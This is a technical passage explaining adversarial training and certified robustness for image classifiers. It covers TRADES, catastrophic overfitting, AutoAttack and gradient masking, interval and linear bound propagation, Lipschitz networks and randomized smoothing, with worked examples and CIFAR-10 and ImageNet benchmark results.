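PGD may miss the worst point, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training minimises this lower bound, whereas certified training uses a provable upper bound. Adversarial training still greatly improves accuracy under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for empirical robustness, lists a normally trained network with 94.78% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% under attack at 8/255. The network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), the paper that made multi-step PGD the standard method for adversarial training, has 87.14% standard accuracy and 44.04% under attack.

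### TRADES

Training only on attacked images tends to lower accuracy on ordinary ones. TRADES, a method from 2019, gives each its own term in the loss:

$$L(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities at $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards the right answer on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the output within the box, whether or not the answer was right. In the two-input network, the probability of A is 0.71 at $(1, 0.5)$ and 0.52 at $(1, 0.1)$, which gives a divergence of 0.072. With $\beta = 5$, the loss at that pair of points is $0.341 + 5 \times 0.072 \approx 0.70$. The attack has to start from a random nearby point because the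 divergence is at its minimum at $x$, where its gradient is zero.

A larger $\beta$ should increase robustness at the expense of standard accuracy, but the gain in robustness can be small. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. When they raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6, standard accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%. The best value was 3. Earlier work had found 5 to be best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that long dominated this benchmark, so copying the setting to a different architecture may lower standard accuracy without improving robustness.

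### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Ten attack steps per update take a lot of computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is older than PGD, takes one large step instead, $x' = x + \epsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. On the two-input network this works just as well, because the margin falls in a straight line and a single step of 0.4 lands on $(1, 0.1)$. It can also work well on real networks. *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020) trained with single steps from random starting points, and its network scores 43.21% on RobustBench, less than a point below the much larger network from 2018.

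But single-step training can collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracies for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at different radii. Accuracy was 74.72% at 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255, but 0.00% at 10/255. A version with random starting points also fell to 0.00%. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network loses its robustness to stronger attacks, often suddenly during training, while its standard accuracy stays high.

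The usual explanation is that single-step training checks only one point per image, at the far end of the step. Training can lower the loss by changing the network so that the gradient at $x$ leads to a correctly classified point, while misclassified points remain elsewhere in the box. The single-step attack then fails on nearly every image, and the training loss is very low. Detecting the problem requires running a multi-step attack on held-out images during training.

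Adding random noise before the step helps. The same WideResNet kept 22.50% at 10/255 when trained with N-FGSM, which adds such noise, and 25.89% with a noiseless variant that changes the shape of the step. Noise may only postpone the collapse to larger radii, though. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), N-FGSM reached 22.68% at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, compared with 23.78% for ten-step PGD. At 32/255, N-FGSM had 0.00% and PGD had 4.13%. A penalty designed to prevent the collapse raised the single-step result to 3.46%. At the usual radii, then, single-step training saves compute with little loss of robustness if the collapse does not occur.

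### More data and larger networks

Multi-step training has a slower problem, robust overfitting, which Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Robustness on test images declines as training continues, even though the training loss keeps falling and standard accuracy is stable. They consider synthetic images from a diffusion model the most effective remedy so far. A diffusion model is a generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. In the standard recipe, it learns only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so the gain doesn't depend on collecting new photographs.

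Wu and colleagues isolated the effect by training the same transformer for the same time on different mixtures of original and synthetic images. Trained on only the 50,000 original images, it reached 77.16% standard accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of the training images came from a pool of 50 million synthetic ones, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. Training on synthetic images alone worked about as well.

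Training a network for longer can improve its robustness more than enlarging it. Starting from a transformer with 85 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 71.31%, Wu and colleagues gained 0.86 percentage points by switching to one with 302 million parameters, and 1.21 points by training the smaller network three times as long. Training the larger network five times as long gained 3.66 points over the original.

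Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model in the adversarial training loss. They add a term that trains the classifier's internal activations on an attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's activations on a slightly noisy copy of the original. Without synthetic images, this raised a WideResNet's standard accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 50 million synthetic images, a transformer gained less than one percentage point on each measure. Both accuracies rose in every case, which is unusual in this field.

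How far could scale alone go? Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula for the loss. For perfectly realistic synthetic images it reduces to

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains. Converted into accuracy, the limit is about 90% at 8/255. They estimate that reaching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available at the time. Their own largest run used about a billionth of that. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude deserves little trust in its details, but it does suggest that larger versions of the same recipe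 won't solve the problem.

The specification may be partly responsible for the limit. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. People also misclassified about a tenth of these images, because the alteration had made the original label a poor fit. A radius of 8/255 is too large for those images, and a network that kept the original label would satisfy the specification but disagree with people.

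### How researchers test empirical robustness

Empirical robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so a figure means little unless the attack is named. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang et al., 2026) tested one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 56.96% under FGSM, 49.12% under 20 steps of PGD, 47.51% under 100 steps of PGD, and 44.28% under AutoAttack.

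The choice of attack can even reverse a comparison. CAS, one of the defensive modules they added to this network, raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 0.90 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 0.88. Their own module raised accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack is the usual standard because it has no settings for the tester to adjust, and so none to adjust badly. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, lists its four parts:

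- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adapts during the attack.
- **APGD-DLR** is the same search with a different loss, a ratio of differences between scores.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest alteration that changes the class, rather than the worst alteration within a fixed radius.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

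AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Talluri writes that AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended networks in 2020 and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

### Gradient masking

Many of those inflated figures came from gradient masking, where a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the counterexamples. Suppose we multiply both scores of the two-input network by 1,000. The predictions do not change anywhere, so $(1, 0)$ is still a counterexample at radius 0.5. But the margin at the original input $(1, 0.5)$ is now 900, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss there is proportional to $e^{-900}$, which a computer rounds to zero. PGD started at that input never moves, so a tester would record a failed attack and might report the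 network as robust. Using the margin as the objective defeats this defence, because the margin's gradient is $(0, 2000)$ and PGD uses only its sign. APGD-DLR was designed to avoid the same problem by using a ratio of score differences, which does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

A defence from 2020, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), hid gradients less obviously. Each layer keeps only its $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which activations are largest and make the output jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the network's behaviour a short distance away. On RobustBench, a k-WTA network has 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. One run of APGD-CE combined with 30 runs of Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, lowered that to 7.40%. In another evaluation, an attack adapted to k-WTA lowered the accuracy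 of a different k-WTA network, which also had adversarial training, to 0.16%.

Such adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for one defence, remain necessary because AutoAttack is fixed and people can build defences that happen to resist it. RobustBench therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operator to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal features. With this operator, the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 73.10% when testers replaced the operator with a smooth approximation to compute gradients. The unmodified network scores 73.71%, so there is no good evidence that the operator added any robustness. Another entry, a 2021 defence based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used images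 computed against the network it was built on.

Defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each prediction are even harder to test. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes them because adaptive attacks frequently break them and a careful evaluation takes a lot of resources. Ordinary adversarial training can also mask gradients. Talluri cites work from 2025 showing that this can happen with TRADES under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and $\beta$.

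Each of these tests also covers only one perturbation set, and robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer against Euclidean perturbations of size 0.5, and it kept 85.40% accuracy under them. According to Huang and colleagues, the same architecture, trained for the same time against boxes of radius 8/255, kept 72.00% under those Euclidean perturbations.

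### Current scores and their cost in accuracy

The highest credible AutoAttack accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 appears to be the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reported in 2025. They measured it themselves (one of their tables gives 74.94%), and RobustBench does not list the network. Bartoldson and colleagues are still first on the leaderboard. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues published a result that came close with a much smaller network.

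| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer ViT-L/2 (2025) | 302 million | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | over 316 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Transformer ViT-B/2 with diffusion activations (2026) | 85 million | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 36 million | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |

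Even the best of these networks fails on a quarter of the test images under attack. The attacks don't measure how many of the remaining images a verifier could prove robust.

Papers on robustness seldom report how much standard accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, the user gives up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated this loss in July 2026 for 186 networks from the leaderboard. The 98 networks in the CIFAR-10 category at 8/255 have a mean standard accuracy of 87.49%, 12.01 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.50%. Part of that gap comes from older architectures. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the mean gap is 7.59 points, and it is 7.92 for the 41 networks with an exact match. The ten most robust networks have a mean standard accuracy of 93.65%, which is an error rate of 6.35%, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

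The accuracy gap is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, it averages 29.47 points against the best ordinary classifier and 17.47 against ordinary classifiers with similar architectures. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the gaps are 17.88 and 8.52 points at the smaller radius of 4/255.

Bunzel uses the leaderboard's AutoAttack column, which lacks the later correction, and so names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, at 75.28%. This doesn't affect the accuracy gaps. However, the comparison by architecture may understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because many of the robust networks were trained on millions of synthetic images and the ordinary ones generally were not. For someone deciding whether to deploy a robust classifier, the relevant comparison is with the ordinary classifier they would otherwise use. On CIFAR-10, the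 accuracy gap could be under four points with the best transformer, or more than twelve with an older network.

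## Proving robustness without exhaustive search

When PGD attacked the two-input network at radius 0.4, the lowest margin it found was 0.1. A proof needs a positive lower bound on the margin over the whole box. Interval and linear bound propagation compute a lower bound from a relaxation, which is a set or function that contains all of the network's behaviour and is easier to bound. Lipschitz certificates and randomized smoothing instead return a radius within which the class cannot change. None of these methods divides the box into cases, so their running time is predictable, but they are all incomplete.

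### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. It starts from the box, which gives an interval for each input, and a ReLU network needs only two rules. If the inputs of a linear layer $z = Wx + b$ lie between $l$ and $u$, then

$$W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b \;\le\; z \;\le\; W^{+} u + W^{-} l + b$$

where $W^{+}$ keeps the positive weights and replaces the others by zero, and $W^{-}$ does the same for the negative weights. A sum is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are as low as possible and those with negative weights are as high as possible. The second rule is for the ReLU, which never falls as its input rises, so it turns $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$.

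For the two-input network at radius 0.4, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The inputs lie in $[0.6, 1.4]$ and $[0.1, 0.9]$.
2. Their sum lies in $[0.7, 2.3]$, which is positive throughout, so $h_1$ lies in $[0.7, 2.3]$ too.
3. Their difference lies in $[-0.3, 1.3]$, so $h_2$ lies in $[0, 1.3]$.
4. The margin is $h_1 - h_2 - 0.1$, so it is at least $0.7 - 1.3 - 0.1 = -0.7$ and at most $2.3 - 0 - 0.1 = 2.2$.

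The lower bound is negative, so IBP proves nothing here, although the margin actually ranges from 0.1 to 1.7. Each neuron's interval is exact. The error comes from the last step, which combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$. The first neuron outputs 0.7 only at $(0.6, 0.1)$, and the second outputs 1.3 only at $(1.4, 0.1)$. No input produces both values, but the intervals don't capture how the two neurons depend on the same inputs.

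The ReLU doesn't cause this. At radius 0.24, both neurons are active throughout the box, so the network is the linear function $2x_2 - 0.1$ there and the margin is at least 0.42, but IBP still returns −0.06. In general, IBP's bound for this network is $0.9 - 4\epsilon$, which is positive only for radii below 0.225.

IBP takes about as much work as running the network twice, and De Palma describes it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation. But at each later layer it treats the intervals from the previous layer as independent, so their excess width usually grows with depth. On a deep network with ordinary training, the final intervals tend to be far too wide to prove anything at useful radii. IBP works much better on networks trained with its bounds in the loss.

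### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by bounding the margin with a linear function of the inputs. A neuron that is active throughout the box needs no approximation. This is true of $h_1$ at radius 0.4, where $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$. The difference $z = x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −0.3 to 1.3, so $h_2$ is unstable, meaning it is active at some points of the box and inactive at others.

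A ReLU's graph bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points never runs below it. The line through the endpoints $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$ gives

$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l) \qquad \text{for } l \le z \le u$$

With $l = -0.3$ and $u = 1.3$, the slope is $1.3 / 1.6 = 0.8125$, and so $h_2 \le 0.8125\,(x_1 - x_2 + 0.3)$. The margin subtracts $h_2$, so an upper bound on $h_2$ gives a lower bound on the margin:

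$$m \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - 0.8125\,(x_1 - x_2 + 0.3) - 0.1 \;=\; 0.1875\,x_1 + 1.8125\,x_2 - 0.34375$$

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is lowest at the corner $(0.6, 0.1)$, where it equals −0.05. The minimum of any linear function over a box is its value at the centre minus $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which here is $0.75 - 0.4 \times 2$.

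That is much closer to the true minimum than −0.7, but it still doesn't prove the specification. At smaller radii the method does better:

| Radius | Lower bound from IBP | Lower bound from linear bounds | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| Largest radius proved | 0.225 | about 0.383 | 0.45 |

Up to a radius of 0.25, both neurons are active everywhere in the box, so the linear bound is exact. Beyond that radius, the bound is $1.15 - 3\epsilon$, while the true minimum is $0.9 - 2\epsilon$. The last entry in the table is the true limit of robustness for this input.

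In a deeper network, the program works backwards from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron in that layer with a line above or below its ReLU, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and the program repeats the step until it reaches the inputs. Each line depends on $l$ and $u$ for its neuron, so the program has to bound every hidden neuron first. It can do that with a separate backward calculation for each neuron, which accounts for most of the extra computation, or with IBP, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

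Loose bounds on the hidden neurons loosen the bound on the margin. Suppose the program could only bound $x_1 - x_2$ between −0.6 and 1.6. At a difference of 0.5, the upper line would then be at 0.8 instead of 0.65, and the bound on the margin would drop from −0.05 to −0.2.

### Optimised slopes

Some bounds require a line below the ReLU instead of above it. An unstable neuron's output is at least 0 and at least $z$, so it is at least $\alpha z$ for every slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The best slope depends on the bound. At radius 0.4, slope 0 gives the exact lower bound of 0.1 on the score of B, whereas slope 1 gives only −0.2. For the upper bound on the margin, slope 1 gives the exact value of 1.7, whereas slope 0 gives 2.2. An ε-δ specification, which limits how far the scores may move in either direction, could need both slopes.

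CROWN, the best-known version of linear bound propagation, picks each slope by a fixed rule, using 1 if the neuron's interval extends further above zero than below, and 0 otherwise. α-CROWN instead improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop optimising at any point and remain sound. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that came first in the 2026 competition, optimises the bounds of the hidden layers and the final layer together in this way. It runs on graphics processors, handles convolutions, transformers and functions such as the sigmoid, and combines the bounds with a search that splits the problem into cases.

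### The limit of bounding one neuron at a time

Optimising slopes does not help the two-input network at radius 0.4, because the bound on the margin uses only the upper line, which is already as low as it can be. The region between $\max(0, z)$ and the upper line is a triangle, and no smaller convex region contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. So −0.05 is the best bound that any convex relaxation of this neuron can give if it describes $h_2$ only in terms of $x_1 - x_2$.

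At $(0.6, 0.1)$ the difference is 0.5, so $h_2$ is 0.5, but the triangle allows any value up to 0.65, where the margin would be −0.05. This 0.65 is the average of the neuron's outputs at two corners, 0 at $(0.6, 0.9)$ and 1.3 at $(1.4, 0.1)$. Those two inputs average to $(1, 0.5)$, where $h_1$ is 1.5 rather than 0.7. A relaxation that tracked $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately could therefore rule out the combination of $h_1 = 0.7$ and $h_2 = 0.65$, and the tightest such relaxation gives the exact minimum, 0.1.

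Researchers call the limit on single-neuron relaxations the convex relaxation barrier. Relaxations that describe a neuron together with all its inputs, or several neurons together, can overcome it, but they can need exponentially many inequalities. As a compromise, a verifier can add only a few of these inequalities, known as cutting planes, and α,β-CROWN also does this. Otherwise the verifier has to split unstable neurons into active and inactive cases.

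In a two-input network, the barrier reduces the provable radius by 0.067. A real network can have thousands of unstable neurons, each with a small triangle of outputs that never occur, and the backward calculation adds up the resulting errors. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable and enlarges the triangles. This is one reason verifiers prove so little about networks from ordinary adversarial training, which does nothing to keep these errors small.

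### Lipschitz certificates

Both kinds of bound propagation start from a given radius and have to repeat the whole calculation for each new input. A Lipschitz certificate needs neither. If the margin can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then it stays positive at every distance below

$$\text{radius} = \frac{m(x)}{K}$$

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) gives each rival class its own constant, and the check requires the lead over that class to exceed the constant times $\epsilon$. The constants depend only on the network, so they need computing only once. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network and a comparison. Murray's certifier takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and covered a test set of 500,000 entries.

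The hard part is finding a good constant. The simplest method multiplies the constants of the layers. When distance means the largest change in any input, a linear layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in a row. In the two-input network, the constants are 2 for the first layer, 1 for the ReLUs and 2 for the subtraction $h_1 - h_2$, so their product is 4. This gives a radius of $0.9 / 4 = 0.225$, the same as with IBP.

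The two methods agree because both allow for the two neurons' outputs changing by $2\epsilon$ in opposite directions at once, which cannot happen. Raising both inputs by the same amount can change $h_1$ but not $h_2$, and raising $x_1$ while lowering $x_2$ by the same amount can change $h_2$ but not $h_1$. The margin's gradient is $(0, 2)$, $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 1)$ or $(0, 0)$, depending on which neurons are active, so the margin never changes by more than $2\epsilon$. Using the true constant of 2 in place of the product gives a radius of 0.45, which is the largest possible.

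A published constant may refer to the scores instead of the margin. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the radius in that case as

$$\frac{m(x)}{L \cdot 2^{1/q}}$$

where $L$ is the constant of the list of scores. The factor $2^{1/q}$ is 2 for boxes, as in the earlier condition that the margin exceed $2\delta$, and $\sqrt{2}$ for Euclidean balls. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also treats the margin radius for general $p$-norms. The scores of the two-input network have $L = 2$, which leads to 0.225 again. Anyone judging a certificate should check which constant it uses, since leaving out the factor when it belongs there would make the radius too large.

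Underestimating $K$ is dangerous for the same reason. An estimate of 1.5 for the two-input network would give a radius of 0.6, even though $(1, 0)$ is a counterexample at distance 0.5. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a matrix's Euclidean constant, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above.

For deep networks with ordinary training, the product of the layer constants is usually so large that the radii are too small to be useful. If each of seven layers contributed an unnecessary factor of 2, the radius would be 128 times too small. Even the exact constant for the whole network would not give such networks useful radii. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary 56-layer network's margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. The margin's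 constant must therefore be at least about 146, and a network with a much smaller margin could be more robust.

### Networks with a built-in constant

The alternative is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known from the start. If no layer increases the distance between two inputs, the whole network doesn't either, so it is 1-Lipschitz. For Euclidean distance, the natural choice for a layer's weights is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing its length.

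Orthogonal weights can also make the product of the layer constants a much tighter bound. The first layer of the two-input network is $\sqrt{2}$ times an orthogonal matrix, so its Euclidean constant is $\sqrt{2}$. The constant of $h_1 - h_2$ is also $\sqrt{2}$. Here the product, 2, equals the length of the margin's gradient $(0, 2)$, so the certificate gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, 0.45.

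An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where the constraint enters:

- **In the loss.** A penalty pulls each weight matrix $W$ towards $W^\top W = I$. In practice training stops short of exact orthogonality, so the constant is only close to 1.
- **In the layer.** Training adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and a fixed formula turns it into an admissible one. For example, $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ is orthogonal whatever $\theta$ is. The program has to evaluate the formula and its gradient at every training step.
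- **In the optimiser.** The weights start out orthogonal, and each update moves them along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of in a straight line.

The activation functions between layers also matter. A ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it discards every negative value, so distances shrink from layer to layer, which reduces the margins. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore sort pairs of values or take absolute values instead. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, although transformers have the best scores under attack.

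A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins close to zero, in which case its certified radii are correct but too small to be useful. Training therefore has to reward large margins. One method, GloRo, adds an "abstain" class whose score is the highest rival score plus the amount by which the margin could shrink within $\epsilon$ of the input. The classifier outputs a real class exactly when that prediction can be certified, so ordinary cross-entropy training with this added class also trains the network to make certifiable predictions.

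For a long time these networks stayed small and did badly on large data sets. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes versions with one and two billion parameters. The optimiser keeps the weights orthogonal, and because large networks are trained in small steps, it can replace a slow matrix exponential with a few terms of its series. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also drop convolutions, because they prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so their network shifts some channels by one position and learns everything else through orthogonal matrices.

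On CIFAR-10, with Euclidean balls as perturbation sets, they report:

| Parameters | Synthetic images | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Synthetic images from a diffusion model added 11.6 points at the largest radius, while doubling the network added less than one. The larger network mainly improved standard accuracy. More data may not be a lasting solution either, since Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added only about five points of certified accuracy.

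On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network has 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A second network of that size, trained for radius 1, has 41.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, compared with 14.2% certified for the earlier model listed for comparison. The gain at 36/255 is smaller. BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz network from 2025 with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% there, so the larger network improved on it by only half a point with 23 times as many parameters. Size isn't the only difference, though, because BRONet trained on synthetic images and the larger network did not. Width seems to help more than depth. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making a network of medium width four times as deep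 raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### Comparing balls with boxes

These Euclidean figures are not comparable with certified accuracies for boxes of the same nominal radius. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the corners of a box with radius $\epsilon$ are at Euclidean distance $\sqrt{3072}\,\epsilon$, or about $55\epsilon$, from its center. A ball therefore needs a radius of 111/255 to contain the 2/255 box, and 1.74 to contain the 8/255 box. The 55.8% in the last row of the table is for a ball of radius 108/255, which is slightly too small to contain the 2/255 box. Bound propagation on networks from certified training has reached 64.41% for that box, though the ball also contains many alterations that the box excludes, such as a large change to a single pixel.

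Some 1-Lipschitz networks measure distance by the largest change in any input, so they certify boxes directly. In an $\ell_\infty$-distance network, each neuron stores a list of reference values and outputs the largest absolute difference between its inputs and those values, plus a constant. If no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, no neuron's output changes by more than $\epsilon$, however many layers there are. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) generalises this with SortNet, whose neurons sort the differences by size and take a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The CIFAR-10 version has six fully connected layers with 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer, and its certificate is again computed directly from the margin.

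### Randomized smoothing

All of the methods so far need to know the network's weights or its structure. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one that nobody could analyse, because it builds a new classifier around it. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier as

$$g(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_y \; \Pr\big[f(x + \delta) = y\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

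In practice, the program makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy, runs the original classifier $f$ on them, and returns the class with the most votes.

Suppose class A gets a share $p$ of the votes at $x$, with $p > 0.5$. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The certified radius in Euclidean distance is then

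$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Suppose $f$ has a straight decision boundary at distance $d$ from $x$. A noisy copy stays on A's side if the noise towards the boundary is less than $d$, so the share of copies classified as A is $p = \Phi(d/\sigma)$, which gives $d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Moving $x$ by $r$ towards the boundary lowers this share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $r = d$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that the share cannot fall faster than this for any other shape of boundary, so the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ holds for every $f$.

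With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$. Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz certificate, because $\Phi^{-1}$ of the vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, no matter how erratic $f$ is.

The two-input network's boundary is almost straight near $(1, 0.5)$ and lies 0.45 from that point. With $\sigma = 0.2$, this distance is 2.25 standard deviations, so about 98.8% of noisy copies are classified as A and the radius is again 0.45. In practice, $p$ must be estimated from a sample. If 988 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as A, the lower bound on $p$ at 99.9% confidence is about 0.973, which reduces the radius to about 0.39.

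### What the vote guarantees and what it costs

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may have a counterexample very close to $x$, in a region so small that few noisy copies land in it. Those few copies don't change the outcome of the vote, so an operator who certifies the vote but deploys the original network has no guarantee.

The guarantee is also statistical. A tester chooses an error probability $\alpha$, counts votes, and computes a lower bound on $p$ that is correct with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower rate would take many more samples. The second claim seems overstated, at least when the votes are unanimous. If all $N$ votes go to A, the lower bound on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/N}$, because any smaller $p$ would produce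 a unanimous vote for A with probability below $\alpha$. Establishing $p \ge 0.99$ then takes 688 votes for an error rate of 0.1%, and 1,375 for a rate a thousand times lower.

Certifying large radii takes many samples. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the radius that a unanimous vote certifies from 1.23 to only 1.91.

Raising $\sigma$ is the other way to get a larger radius, but the noise hides details that the classifier needs, so accuracy at small radii falls. Sun and colleagues found that the best noise level varies greatly between images, and that no single level works well at both small and large radii. The program could choose $\sigma$ for each image, but the radius formula compares votes at $x$ and $x'$ under the same noise. If the program chose a different $\sigma$ at $x'$, the vote there could have a different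 result.

They solve it by smoothing the choice of $\sigma$ as well. A first vote sets the noise level and certifies a radius within which that choice would not change. A second vote classifies the image with that noise and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the error probabilities add up. Each prediction takes about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 rose by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% relative to earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image.

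Diffusion models, which generate images, have brought larger gains. They can remove most of the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier processes it, so the classifier needn't tolerate noise itself. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists certified accuracies on ImageNet at radius 1. Two methods that use diffusion models reach 54.3% and 67.0%, and the best methods without them reach about 45%. All of these are at least twice the 22.4% of the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network.

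That advantage takes a lot of computation. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured about 3 minutes per ImageNet image for plain smoothing, and 25.6 and 36.5 minutes for the two diffusion methods. At 25.6 minutes each, certifying the 50,000 images of the standard ImageNet validation set one after another would take almost two and a half years. According to Hu and colleagues, most evaluations therefore use at most 1,000 images, which means a sampling error of about plus or minus three percentage points. Smoothing also multiplies the computation needed for every prediction, because the deployed classifier must process many noisy copies of each input, although predicting a class takes far fewer copies than certifying a radius.

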